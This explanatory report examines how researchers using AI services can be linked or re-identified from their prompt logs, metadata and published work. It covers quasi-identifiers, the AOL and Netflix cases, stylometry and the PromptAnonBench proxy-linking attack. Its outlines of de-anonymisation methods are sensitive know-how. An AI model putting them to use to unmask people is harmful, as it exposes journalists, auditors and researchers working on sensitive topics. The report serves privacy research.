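# Identifying Anonymous Researchers from Their AI Service Logs

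## What AI services record and when a researcher counts as anonymous

AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude run on the computers of the companies that offer them, and the company usually keeps a copy of each user's questions and the model's replies. Researchers now do much of their daily work through these services. They draft papers, debug analysis code, try out ideas and ask about other people's results, in conversations that can run for months. Over time, the company's copies come to resemble a laboratory notebook.

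Researchers who want to stay anonymous may sign up under an invented name, send their questions through an intermediary, or trust the company to remove names before its staff read anything. Whether this keeps them anonymous depends on what the records contain, who holds them and what else the holder knows.

In this report, the provider is the company that runs the model and receives the questions. A conversation log is the stored record of a user's prompts (the questions and instructions), uploaded files and the model's replies. Metadata is whatever else the provider records about a conversation, such as the account, payment, network address, device and time. Researchers include academics, independent scholars, journalists, security testers who look for weaknesses in software, and people who study the AI companies themselves.

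### The contents of a research log

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) defines user content to include prompts, uploaded files, images, audio and video, and data from connected services, which are other accounts that a user has allowed ChatGPT to read. Separate agreements govern business customers and developers who use OpenAI's programming interface. For a research project, user content can include nearly all of the work. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked together for almost a year on problems about the equations of fluid flow, making heavy use of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes Buckmaster's description of the Codex sessions, "into which we had been putting all our drafts".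 Anyone who read those sessions would have seen the unpublished results and, presumably, the false starts.

Coding agents produce the fullest logs. A coding agent is a model that can open files, run commands and edit programs on a user's computer, and that reads the results before it chooses its next step. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 coding agent sessions from software developers who had installed a tool that logs them publicly. The logs hold the user's prompts and the agent's replies, along with every file edit, shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) and code search, and what each of these returned. More than 6,600 sessions also include reasoning traces, the working text that a model writes before it answers. The collection has 229,000 human prompts, 2 million agent actions and 11.6 million logged events, or about nine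 actions and fifty events per prompt. Most of such a log is therefore material that the user did not write and may never have looked at. The tool records on the developer's side, so the provider's copy may not match it event for event, but the model must still receive the text of any file it works on.

Some of that material can identify the user directly. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, a documentation page for its coding agent Claude Code, the program sends Anthropic all prompts and outputs. When a session runs in the cloud, Anthropic also copies the user's whole repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history, onto a machine it manages. At the start of every session, Claude Code loads the name of the working directory, the operating system and, for projects under version control, the current branch and the most recent saved changes. On most computers the path to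 a personal folder includes the login name, so a directory such as "/home/jsmith/enzyme-paper" reveals a surname and a topic before the user has asked anything. When Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tried to match the SWE-chat prompts with the people who wrote them, in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, they first deleted every file path, web address, username and repository name, since any of these could have revealed the writer.

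Claude Code sends file paths to Anthropic as part of the conversation. A quick reader of Anthropic's documentation could miss this, because the company excludes code and file paths from the operational measurements, such as speed and reliability, that Claude Code also reports. The "/feedback" command uploads the full conversation history, including code. Before Claude Code fetches a web page, it also sends the site's name, but not the rest of the address, to Anthropic for a safety check. It does this by default even when the user runs the model through another company's cloud.

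Many services also condense conversations into a memory, a set of notes about the user that the model consults in later chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT's notes can come from past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI stores saved memories apart from the chats, so deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete what ChatGPT noted from it. The summary that users can inspect sorts the notes under headings such as work and education, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. Claude keeps short files by topic and adds to them during the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives examples of what Claude remembers, including the status of a user's projects and who the user's manager is. Another example is the city, headcount and speakers of a conference the user is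 organising, from which most people in the field could name the organiser.

Claude's memory is on by default for personal plans, and by default it leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects. This is a modest case of data minimisation, which means collecting, keeping and sharing no more data than a stated purpose needs. The exclusions do not cover unpublished research ideas. The memory also condenses clues scattered over months of conversation into a few short notes, so somebody trying to identify a user would have less to collect.

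People also tell the model about themselves. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, examined 1.24 million ChatGPT messages donated by users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5 per cent of them, most often about jobs and education. The figure is only a rough guide to how often researchers mention an employer or a degree, because a language model did the counting and the donors were paid volunteers from a crowd-work site.

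### Metadata, accounts and the meaning of "anonymous"

Metadata needs less interpretation. When someone opens an account, OpenAI collects their name, contact details, date of birth and, if they are a paying user, payment information. At each use, the browser or device sends its IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), its type and settings, and the date and time. OpenAI also records the device's name and identifiers, estimates the user's general location and, if the user agrees, uploads their address book. Anthropic may ask holders of consumer accounts to confirm their age or identity under a policy in force since July 2026, summarised in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. An outside firm, Persona, processes the documents and facial data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*.

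Most researchers are therefore not anonymous to their provider. Pham and colleagues describe it as a current industry norm that users must often register with their real identities to get a service's full functions. An employee with the right access can find out who wrote a conversation by looking up the account, without analyzing the writing style or subject matter. Linking, or establishing that two records come from the same person, matters only when the conversation is no longer connected to the account, or the account to the person.

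A record's anonymity depends on who is reading it. Its anonymity set is everyone who could have produced it, given what that reader knows. A researcher is anonymous to the reader while the set contains more than one plausible person, and a larger set gives more protection. The same transcript can be anonymous to a stranger who finds it online and linked to a full name by the company that produced it.

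### Four situations in which linking matters

**Pseudonymous accounts and proxies.** A pseudonymous account has a stable label that does not name its holder. A researcher can create one by registering with a new email address and an invented name. A provider creates one whenever it replaces a name with a number; an earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* gave "USER12345" as an example. Because the label links all of the holder's conversations, one careless message can be enough to identify who wrote them all.

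An anonymising proxy, which forwards users' prompts to a provider, also removes the label. In the arrangement that Pham and colleagues describe, the user buys credit from the proxy, sometimes anonymously. The proxy strips or obscures the user's IP address, identity and timing, submits the prompt and passes back the reply. Some proxies also rewrite the prompt to remove names and identifying habits of style. The provider still reads the text it receives. Cryptographic methods can hide the text too, but Pham and colleagues consider them too resource-intensive for normal use. They consider specially protected hardware too limited to certain models or providers. Users must also trust the proxy not to mishandle their prompts, without formal proof that it doesn't.

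**De-identified logs inside the company.** Staff may work with logs from which the provider has removed names and other direct identifiers. The remaining text may still help identify the user. Zaman and Garimella found that a model could often infer a user's country and gender even after they had filtered out users' own statements about these. A provider can de-identify logs by destroying the link between text and account or by keeping the link where the analyst cannot see it. Anthropic's earlier policy appears to have described the second approach. The company separated flagged conversations from the user's ID before it trained safety models on them, but reserved the right to re-identify them to enforce its rules. OpenAI now promises not to attempt re-identification "unless required by law", an exception that would have no purpose if re-identification were impossible.

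**Logs that leave the company.** Some users agree to make their logs public. The developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their sessions, and the records include the names of their accounts or repositories. Other logs are published without names. WildChat, a public collection of about 3.2 million conversations with OpenAI's models, includes for each conversation a scrambled form of the sender's IP address, the state and country, and some technical details of the browser. The same address always produces the same code, so Pham and colleagues could use the code and the browser details to group conversations by author without knowing who any author was.

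Outsiders can also obtain logs through legal compulsion, theft, or the sale of a company. OpenAI reserves the right to disclose personal data to government authorities, "industry peers" and other third parties. It may do so to meet a legal duty, for example, or if it determines "in our sole discretion" that its terms have been breached. Pham and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of users' most sensitive conversations that, in a lawsuit, "we could be required to produce that."

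**Aggregate usage data** consists of counts and summaries that a company publishes or uses internally in place of individual conversations. Baumann and colleagues report that 18.2 per cent of prompts to coding agents asked for an explanation of existing code, which reveals nothing about any one developer. But a summary of what a handful of people asked about a rare mineral could reveal a good deal about them. The strictest protection is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result, but a provider has to choose to apply it.

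### Who might do the linking

The provider as an organisation, acting through its ordinary decisions, has access to the most information, including the content, the metadata, the account records and the named histories of its other customers. It can compare an unlabelled conversation with those histories, even if the conversation came through a proxy. Pham and colleagues model the provider as "honest-but-curious", meaning that it serves every request without tampering but may try to work out who the senders are. They make this assumption for a test, and it is not evidence that any company does this.

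An insider is an employee or contractor who uses their access to the logs for a purpose the provider has not approved. A support worker may see an account page, while an analyst may see only de-identified text. The definition includes contractors because OpenAI shares personal data with hosting companies, customer service firms and safety services, which may use it only on OpenAI's instructions. An insider probably cannot compare one conversation with millions of histories as easily or discreetly as the organisation can. But an insider trained in the researcher's discipline may not need to, because someone who knows which four groups work on a problem can recognise a project from the way its author frames the question.

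An outsider obtains the logs through a public release, a theft, a purchase or a court order. Outsiders usually lack the account records, so they rely on the text of the logs and whatever the researcher has published under a real name, such as papers, code, talks and posts. Some outsiders, though, can identify the researcher without any inference. When a person joins a business account, OpenAI allows that account's administrators to access the person's conversations, and it may tell an employer that someone has registered with a work email address. A scientist who worries about the provider may overlook a university administrator who can read the same log with the name attached.

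### What a reader can learn, and why researchers mind

Linking records means establishing that they have the same author, which does not require a name. A reader who links forty unsigned conversations still doesn't know who wrote them, but can combine the clues from all forty. Re-identification goes further and attaches a real name to a record that had none. Pham and colleagues make a similar distinction between two tasks. In clustering, the provider groups unlabelled conversations by presumed author. In attribution, it takes one unlabelled conversation and asks which of its registered users most probably wrote it, with "none of them" as a permitted answer. That option matters because some people who use a proxy have never had an account with the provider, so a method that always picked a user would attribute their conversations to the wrong person.

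Both tasks depend on similarities between texts. Stylometry infers authorship from measurable habits of writing, such as favourite words or sequences of letters. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, computed so that similar texts have similar lists. It reflects subject matter as well as style. Recall is the share of all targets that a method correctly identifies, and precision is the share of its proposed identifications that are correct. A method that proposes names for 10 of 100 anonymous researchers and gets 9 right has a recall of 9 per cent and a precision of 90 per cent, so it misses most of the researchers but still identifies nine.

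De-identified text can also reveal a research direction. An analyst may learn from it that someone has nearly proved a certain theorem, or that a certain compound works, without knowing or caring who wrote it.

Researchers who worry about priority, the credit for being first, are mainly concerned that an AI provider could use their drafts, and removing names does little to prevent that. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems, asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on or had access to his Codex sessions, according to Willison. He had never been anonymous to OpenAI, and he was asking about his drafts.

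Anonymity matters more when the research subject is sensitive. A scholar who studies extremist recruitment or illegal drug markets, or a historian who works on a living family's secrets, asks questions that look bad out of context. A journalist's prompts may describe a source. These people can often accept that a company knows somebody asked, as long as nobody can tell who. But linking their questions to one another may alone be enough to expose them, because a question about a leaked document reveals more when it is tied to another about a particular ministry.

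When the adversary is a government, it wants the researcher's name, and a legal demand can get it the metadata along with the text. An invented account name gives little protection if the same record includes a payment card and a home IP address. A proxy that withholds both leaves the provider with less to hand over, though the proxy's operator may then receive the demand.

People who study the provider have a different difficulty, because they want to hide from the company that reads their prompts. If the company recognises an auditor's accounts, it can block them, or it can treat them better than ordinary customers' accounts, so that the audit measures the wrong thing. It can do this by linking the accounts to each other, without learning who the auditor is. Security testers are also unusually easy to notice, because their prompts resemble the misuse that automated filters look for. Under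 Anthropic's earlier policy, flagged conversations were the ones the company could choose to re-identify. OpenAI may retain the content of a banned account after its holder asks for deletion.

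## How few details it takes to single out one researcher

A few common details in an unsigned research log may together identify its author. For example, the log may show that the user studies soil bacteria, lives in Portugal, prefers a particular statistical method and has a grant deadline in March. Perhaps only one person fits all four descriptions, even though many people fit each one.

Privacy researchers call such details quasi-identifiers. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) defines a quasi-identifier as a set of data elements that in combination belong to one person, or almost one. Sweeney's best-known example combines five-digit US postal code, sex and date of birth, which people routinely write on forms. Sweeney estimated that this combination was unique for 87 per cent of Americans in 1990. *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the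 US Population* (Golle, 2006) repeated the calculation and got 61 per cent for 1990 and 63 per cent for 2000. Golle could not fully explain the gap, but suspected that the 1990 data gave ages by postal code only in five-year bands. Golle's lower estimate is probably safer, since the paper explains its method in enough detail for others to check, and it still means that these three facts single out most Americans.

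The publisher of a hospital table can check each column and decide which ones are risky, but a conversation log has no columns. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, argue that any detail a searcher knows about a target becomes an identifier for that target. Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Anonymous in Name Only*, make a similar point about web searches, arguing that no list of risky items can cover everything that might identify someone in free text. In a research log, the identifying detail could be an unusual instrument, a co-author's initials, or a reviewer's complaint that the user pasted in for help with the reply.

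### The arithmetic in bits

Bits measure how much a detail narrows the field, with each bit halving the number of candidates. A detail that fits a share p of the population supplies −log₂(p) bits, so one that fits one person in eight supplies three. Singling out one person among N takes log₂(N) bits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, puts the number needed to single out one person in the whole world at just under 33.

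If the world has ten million researchers, a round number for illustration, singling one out takes log₂(10,000,000), or about 23.3 bits of information. A reader of an anonymous log might collect those bits as follows.

| What the log shows | Share of researchers who fit | Bits | People left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subfield | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 1,000 |
| Country | 1 in 20 | 4.3 | 50 |
| Method | 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 5 |
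| Deadline | 1 in 5 | 2.3 | 1 |

More than half of the bits come from the subfield, because research specialities are small. A problem that only ten people in the world work on would supply almost 20 bits by itself. Most members of the public have no detail that identifies them so narrowly, and researchers can hardly avoid revealing theirs, because it is the problem they need help with.

The "1" in the last row is an average. The log's author certainly fits all four details, and each of the other 9,999,999 researchers has a one in ten million chance of fitting them too, so on average one other person does. The chance that nobody else fits is about 37 per cent. Golle's formula for shared birthdays gives the same share of people with a unique birthday when 365 people's birthdays are scattered at random over 365 days. To be 95 per cent sure that the author is the only match, the reader needs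 about 4.3 more bits, such as one further detail that only one researcher in twenty shares.

Totals in bits can make people look more identifiable than they are. In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, Cook adds up the bits in postal code, sex and date of birth and gets 29.7. Golle calculated from census data that these three details single out 63 per cent of people in the United States, although 29.7 bits might seem enough to identify everyone in a population of between 2²⁸ and 2²⁹.

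Singling someone out gets harder only slowly as the population grows, since each doubling adds just one bit to the information needed. *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (2018) examined records of which apps 3.5 million people used. Five apps chosen at random from a person's list singled out 46 per cent of people in a sample of one million and 32 per cent in the full set.

An average can also hide the person at greatest risk. Low Entropy's *Entropy and Privacy Analysis*, a blog post about web privacy, describes 100 people split into a group of 99 and a group of one. Disclosing everyone's group reveals only 0.08 bits per person on average, but it reveals 6.64 bits about the person who is alone, enough to single them out. The only user of a rare instrument is in the same position, and so is anyone in a published statistic that covers very few people.

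### When the details overlap

The table multiplies the shares together, which is correct only if the details are independent. EFF gives a simple example of details that are not. A birthday gives 8.5 bits of information and a star sign gives 3.6, but the two together still give only 8.5 because the birthday determines the star sign. Details can also overlap partly. If a person is known to have been born in December, learning that they are a Capricorn adds 1.6 bits. The correct method is to ask how common each new detail is among the people who match all the earlier ones.

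Details about research overlap a great deal, because people in a subfield share tools and calendars. Suppose the method in the table is standard in the author's subfield, where eight in ten people use it, compared with one in ten researchers overall. Suppose also that most of the subfield submits to the same annual conference, so the deadline fits nine in ten of them. The method then narrows the 50 people left after subfield and country to 40, and the deadline narrows them to 36. Together, the four details provide 18 bits of information instead of 23, and a reader who picked one of the 36 at random would have a 1 in 36 chance of being right.

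Overlap between details can also make someone easier to identify. If only one person in 100 in the subfield uses the method, the expected number of candidates falls from 50 to 0.5, so the author is probably the only one left even before the reader considers the deadline. An economist who borrows a technique from particle physics is easier to find than the separate frequencies of economists and the technique would suggest. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of software that anonymises text, gives a similar example, in which a 30-year-old female chief executive is easier to re-identify than a 50-year-old male one. Sweeney concluded that the frequency of a combination has to be measured in the whole population, because the frequencies of its parts do not generally predict it.

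Nobody has such a table for researchers, so bit totals for research logs are rough estimates. A reader who multiplies shares will often be too confident about people whose work is typical of their field.

### AOL and Netflix

Two data releases in 2006 showed that details of this kind could identify people in practice. On 31 July the internet company AOL posted three months of its customers' web searches on a public site for academics. The files held about 20 million queries from around 650,000 users, according to *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026). AOL had replaced each user's name with a number. Journalists soon identified one user, Thelma Arnold, with the help of searches about her neighbourhood, though AOL had already withdrawn the files. Its spokesman told Internet News that the release was a "screw up" and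 that search queries can themselves include identifying information (*AOL Leaked Search Queries*, 2006).

AOL replaced users' names with numbers that linked each person's searches, as the label on a pseudonymous account does. Those links made it possible for journalists to identify one user, but a single identification doesn't show how many others were equally easy to find.

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered a million dollars for a better way to predict them. It had removed everything except the ratings and their dates. Narayanan and Shmatikov tried to measure how much an outsider would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record.

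Their program scored every record on how well it fitted the known ratings and dates. Rare films counted for more, because a match on an obscure film rules out more people. The program accepted the top record only if its score beat the runner-up's by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise it reported no match. To simulate an outsider's knowledge, the researchers took a few ratings from a subscriber's record and made them less exact.

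The program singled out 99 per cent of records from eight ratings, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates correct to within three days were enough to single out 68 per cent. For the rest, the uncertainty fell from 19 bits to about three, leaving roughly eight candidates. When the researchers deleted the target's record and ran the search again, the program usually reported correctly that the person was not there.

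They also proved why so few details are enough. Suppose that each known detail fits at most one in ten of the wrong records. Among N records, the expected number of wrong ones that fit all m known details is then at most N divided by 10 to the power m. With ten million records, that is at most one wrong record after seven details and 0.01 after nine. The number of details needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of records. The proof assumes that the known details are chosen at random from the person's record. The clues in a research log often come from a single project and overlap, so more of them are needed. Narayanan and Shmatikov give a similar warning about their own data, where films share audiences and the information from each film cannot simply be added up.

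### Being unique and being identified

A record can be unique and still have no name attached. To attach one, a reader needs a second source that contains both the name and the same details. For the Netflix records, Narayanan and Shmatikov used public reviews on the film website IMDb, where some people post under their real names. IMDb's rules limited their sample to a few dozen users. They matched two of these users to Netflix records, each with a score at least 15 standard deviations above the runner-up. The record matched to one of them showed strong opinions about political documentaries that the user had never posted on IMDb. Nobody confirmed the matches, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample was too small to give a rate. The 99 per cent figure applies when somebody already knows eight ratings, and getting those ratings along with a name is a separate problem.

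Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the name, address, postal code, birth date and sex of 54,805 people. It could be joined to hospital records that also gave postal code, birth date and sex. Sweeney later tried the same approach on volunteers who had donated their DNA data to the Personal Genome Project. According to Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, 579 of the volunteers had given their postal code, birth date and sex, and Sweeney's team named 241 of them, or 42 per cent. The project confirmed that 97 per cent of the names were right, allowing for nicknames. More than half of the 579 stayed unnamed, even though they had given the same three details.

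Under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, Google must share anonymised search data with competing search engines. The European Commission's rules remove user identifiers, keep only the day and approximate location of each search, suppress queries that contain rare names or words, and break each user's history into fragments of at most three related queries. Two teams examined six months of the resulting data from 2026. Sánchez and colleagues found that about 44 per cent of the 4.87 billion search records from Ireland had a unique combination of query, location, language, device type and day.

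D'Entremont and colleagues started with 98,501 named people in six countries and looked for them in the data. Many had spoken at conferences or written papers presented there, so the team knew where they had been and when, and could look up their employers and interests. A language model then searched the data for fragments that matched these details, such as a visitor's search for the login page of a university in another country. The team proposed 1,972 matches, which Google checked against its own account records. Google confirmed 93, rejected 1,118 and could not settle 761. Almost half of the records in the Irish data were unique, but the team correctly identified only 7 of the 7,087 people it looked for there, or one in a thousand.

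This is good evidence that a unique record is often hard to name, and that most plausible-looking matches can be wrong. It is weaker evidence that research logs are safe, because the team had only fragments to work with, whereas a research conversation can run to hundreds of messages on one subject. Each correct match also took only about three hours of work, or €105 in labour. (Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study but had no role in its design.) Sánchez and colleagues, using the same kind of data, identified dozens of private individuals by searching for phrases such as "my name", which often came before the user's full name. They also consider prompts to AI systems much more revealing than ordinary searches, because users explain their circumstances to get a better answer. Experiments on real prompts, such as those of Pham and colleagues, measure more directly how often prompts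 can be linked to known users.

### The published record as the second source

Unlike Netflix subscribers, researchers have careers that depend on publishing, under their own names, the same material that fills their logs. A paper gives the topic, the methods, the data and the authors' employers. A conference programme shows which city its speakers were due to be in, and on which days. Public code can contain the same file names and functions as a coding agent's log. Grant announcements may be the most useful source for someone reading a log before the research is published, because they describe work the holder has not yet done.

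A log that is anonymous today can therefore become attributable later, even if the log doesn't change. Suppose a de-identified conversation from March contains a half-finished proof of an unusual inequality. In March, several groups could have written it. In September, a preprint appears with the same inequality, odd notation and worked example. Anyone who kept the log can now find the authors with a single search. A passage that matches only one paper in the world supplies nearly all of the 23.3 bits discussed above at once. The delay can be very short when AI does much of the work. In a 2026 case described below, a preprint appeared about two weeks after the idea formed.

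The paper's author list usually leaves some doubt about who typed the prompts. Choosing among six co-authors takes only 2.6 bits of information, which the rest of the log may supply. For example, the user may keep asking about the statistics, and the paper may credit one author with the analysis.

Once someone has linked a set of data to a real person, any new alias that can be tied to the same data also loses its anonymity, which Narayanan and Shmatikov describe as a loss of "forward privacy". One published paper can therefore also expose the abandoned ideas and unpublished projects in a researcher's pseudonymous account. Testing de-identified logs against what is public that day doesn't show that they will stay anonymous. Deleting the logs before the research is published would help, but a provider can't know when that will be.

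### When two people have the same idea

Matching a log to a paper by its ideas works only if few people have the same idea at the same time. Scientists have always sometimes had the same idea at once, and AI makes this more common. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes a 2026 case in quantum cryptography. The problem was about unclonable encryption, which aims to encrypt a message so that nobody can split the encrypted message into two copies that both reveal the original once the key is known. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Amit Sahai, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had both heard the open question at the same institute in Berkeley. Sahai worked on it with Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara, while Ragavan worked separately. Both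 efforts used the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and both papers credit it with the core ideas. The researchers submitted the two preprints three hours and 18 minutes apart.

A reader who matched a de-identified log from one of these projects to the literature by its main result would find two papers. They could also find a third, because the construction that the model first proposed to Ananth and Sahai was essentially one that Anne Broadbent, a professor at the University of Ottawa, and several collaborators had published earlier that year. Other people who had heard the question could have asked the same model without publishing anything. Ananth said that people now tend to check first whether GPT can solve a newly mentioned problem.

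Once a reader knows what the user asked and which model answered, the answer may do little more to identify the user, because the model could give much the same one to anybody. The user's contributions are a better guide to who they are. Ragavan had the system work in two-hour stretches, checked its progress after each and redirected it when necessary. Ananth and Sahai used a system built at UCLA that helps models to propose and criticise solutions. Ragavan's log would probably look quite different from theirs, even though both proofs solved the same problem. A reader who ignored these differences and credited Ragavan's log to whoever submitted the result first would have named Ananth and Sahai.

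## Experiments that link anonymous prompts to known users

Even when an unsigned log contains no identifying facts, a reader can compare its wording with text by people they can already name. Stylometry does this by measuring writing habits. In *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), Arvind Narayanan gives the example of "since" and "because", which are nearly interchangeable but which people use in different proportions. One person's proportion typically gives less than one bit of information about who they are, but many such habits together make a profile.

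Modern authorship attribution dates from the early 1960s, when the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace worked out who had written the disputed Federalist papers, eighteenth-century essays supporting the United States constitution. Programs now measure many more features of a text. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016), in *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, used a standard set that covers word length, vocabulary richness, and the frequency of letters, digits and punctuation marks. It also covers function words such as "of" and "the", the order of nouns and verbs, and misspellings. Another common method is to count character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters. Counts of four-character runs capture word endings, punctuation and favourite words together, and they work in most languages.

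Early studies chose among a few hundred candidate authors at most. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, raised the number to 100,000. They removed a few posts, usually three, from one blog and had a program rank all the blogs by how well their remaining posts matched the removed ones. The program put the right blog first in over 20 per cent of cases, against one in 100,000 for a random guess. In about 35 per cent of cases the right blog was among the top 20, a list short enough to check by hand. When the program was allowed to give no answer, its precision rose from 20 per cent to over 80 per cent and its recall fell by half. Out of 100 anonymous samples, it would name an author for about twelve and be right about ten of them.

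The program found the right author more often when it had more text: about 7.5 per cent of the time with one post and about 25 per cent with ten. It did worse when it had to match a blog to a different blog by the same person, succeeding in about 12 per cent of cases.

Identifying writers is harder still when the known and unknown texts are of different kinds. In experiments with up to 50 authors, Overdorf and Greenstadt identified 83.5 per cent of them when both sets of texts were of the same kind (blogs, tweets or Reddit comments). Accuracy fell to 34.3 per cent when the kinds differed, although special methods raised it to as much as 70 per cent. Somebody trying to match prompts to a scientist using only published papers would face this problem, but a provider can avoid it by comparing prompts with other prompts.

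### Why prompts are harder than blog posts

Prompts are short. Pham and colleagues report that the median post in the 2012 blog collection had 335 words, while the median conversation had 45 words from the user in the chat logs they studied and 58 in the coding logs. Prompts are also instructions. A person may write quite differently when asking for a bug fix than when asking for a cover letter, and neither request is much like the prose of a blog.

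In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) tested how well writing style identifies the users who wrote short prompts. They took 1,034 users from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the opening prompts of 20 conversations from each. The median prompt had 98 characters. They trained a program on 16 of each user's prompts, tuned it on two and tested it on the other two. The best version picked the right user on the first guess 64.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing.

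Most of this came from word choice. A method that counted words and pairs of words reached 63.0 per cent by itself, and one that used embeddings reached 52.4 per cent. Patel and colleagues attribute the difference to the embedding model having learned to place texts with the same meaning close together, which discards much of the difference between "fix this" and "could you please correct the following". A third method used ten general measures of style, such as average word length and the share of punctuation, and reached only 24.9 per cent. People differed on these measures, but each person's results also varied with the topic and length of the prompt.

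The 64.2 per cent figure applies only when the author is on the list. The program did poorly when it also had to recognise strangers. Patel and colleagues measured the error rate at the cut-off where the program accepts strangers as often as it rejects genuine users. This equal error rate was 38 per cent for the word-counting method and 42 per cent for the best identifier, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. With a cut-off strict enough to accept only 1 per cent of strangers, the word-counting method recognised 16.6 per cent of genuine prompts.

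The identification figure may be a little too high. The filters removed prompts that were not in English, were very short or long, or contained only code or a link, but they did not remove repeated prompts. Someone who pastes the same long template into the chatbot every day is easy to recognise, and Patel and colleagues chose the users with the most prompts, who may be more likely to do this.

Still, there is some evidence that writing habits may last long enough for a provider to use a researcher's old conversations as a fair guide to how they write now. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months. The complexity of users' messages grew by only 6 to 10 per cent, while the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times larger. They also describe a separate study of WildChat, which found that a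 user's phrasing settles within the first three to five conversations.

### How PromptAnonBench works

Pham and colleagues came closest to testing the case of a researcher who hides behind a proxy. In their benchmark, PromptAnonBench, many people have used a provider under their own accounts, then all switch at some point to sending their prompts through an anonymising proxy. The proxy is honest and passes on only the text. The provider compares each new anonymous conversation with the old ones, which it still holds with names attached. The attack may also return "none of them", since some of the proxy's customers never had an account.

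The benchmark uses real prompts from two sources. The first, *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), collected conversations from a chatbot that was free to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. Visitors didn't need an account, and software deleted names, phone numbers and similar details before release. Pham and colleagues counted each combination of scrambled IP address and browser details as one user, which gave them 172,509 conversations from 25,357 users after cleaning, about seven each.

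The second source is an early release of about 6,000 conversations from SWE-chat, the collection of coding agent sessions. Its labels are much better because most sessions include a GitHub username. Cleaning left 3,989 conversations from 146 users, about 27 each. The tests used only English conversations with Anthropic's models, which covered nearly 90 per cent of the users.

In both sources, Pham and colleagues kept only what the user had typed, leaving out the model's replies, the tool definitions and everything that a coding agent reads from the user's files. A real provider would have all of this, so in this respect the test is harder than the provider's task would be in practice.

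They then sorted each collection by date, treated the most recent quarter of the conversations as anonymous, and used the earlier three quarters as the provider's named histories. They tried six selections from those histories, some running up to the start of the anonymous quarter and others ending one or two quarters before it. A quarter here means a fourth of the conversations, not three months, and because SWE-chat was growing quickly, its last quarter may cover only a few weeks.

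To compare conversations, the attack first turns each one into 3,072 numbers. It does this either with Google's embedding model Gemini Embedding 2, which reads up to the first 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), or by counting the 3,072 most common four-character runs and giving less weight to those that appear in almost every conversation. It then chooses as the author the owner of the most similar conversation, the user whose average is closest, or the user picked by a classifier trained to tell all the known users apart. Each method also produces a measure of confidence, and the attack reports a match only when that measure is above a chosen cut-off.

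Two rates describe how well this works:

- The **detection and identification rate** is the share of known users for whom the attack links at least one anonymous conversation to the right account.
- The **false acceptance rate** is the share of unknown users for whom the attack wrongly links at least one conversation to somebody's account.

Both rates count people rather than conversations. Someone who sends thirty anonymous conversations counts as linked if just one is correctly linked to them, which is reasonable because a provider would often need only one correct link. The same rule applies to strangers, so the more they write, the more chances there are to mistake them for someone else.

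### What the attack found

Lowering the cut-off raises both the detection rate and the false acceptance rate, so a detection rate means little unless the false acceptance rate is reported with it. Pham and colleagues mainly report detection at 10 per cent false acceptance.

| | Coding agents (SWE-chat) | General chat (WildChat) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known users among the anonymous ones | about 30 | about 500 to 1,500 |
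| Known users linked at least once | about 50–75% | up to about 10% |
| Random guessing | at most 5% | at most 1% |
| Conversations per user, on average | 27 | 7 |

The coding figure amounts to between 15 and 23 people, few enough for chance to matter. If the attack linked 18 of 30 people, or 60 per cent, the true rate for developers of this kind could plausibly be from about 42 to 75 per cent. The WildChat figure is based on far more people, and 10 per cent of them is between 50 and 150. In one case the attack linked two WildChat conversations held five months apart, from among more than 40,000 others.

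The gap between the two groups probably has several causes. Coding users had nearly four times as many conversations, which gives the attack more history and more chances at a correct link. Pham and colleagues also found that the embedding attacks tended to work better on longer conversations. Developers also return to the same project day after day, whereas someone using a free chatbot may ask for a poem, then a recipe, and return to neither. Most researchers are more like the developers in this respect, since a doctoral student, for example, may ask about one protein for four years.

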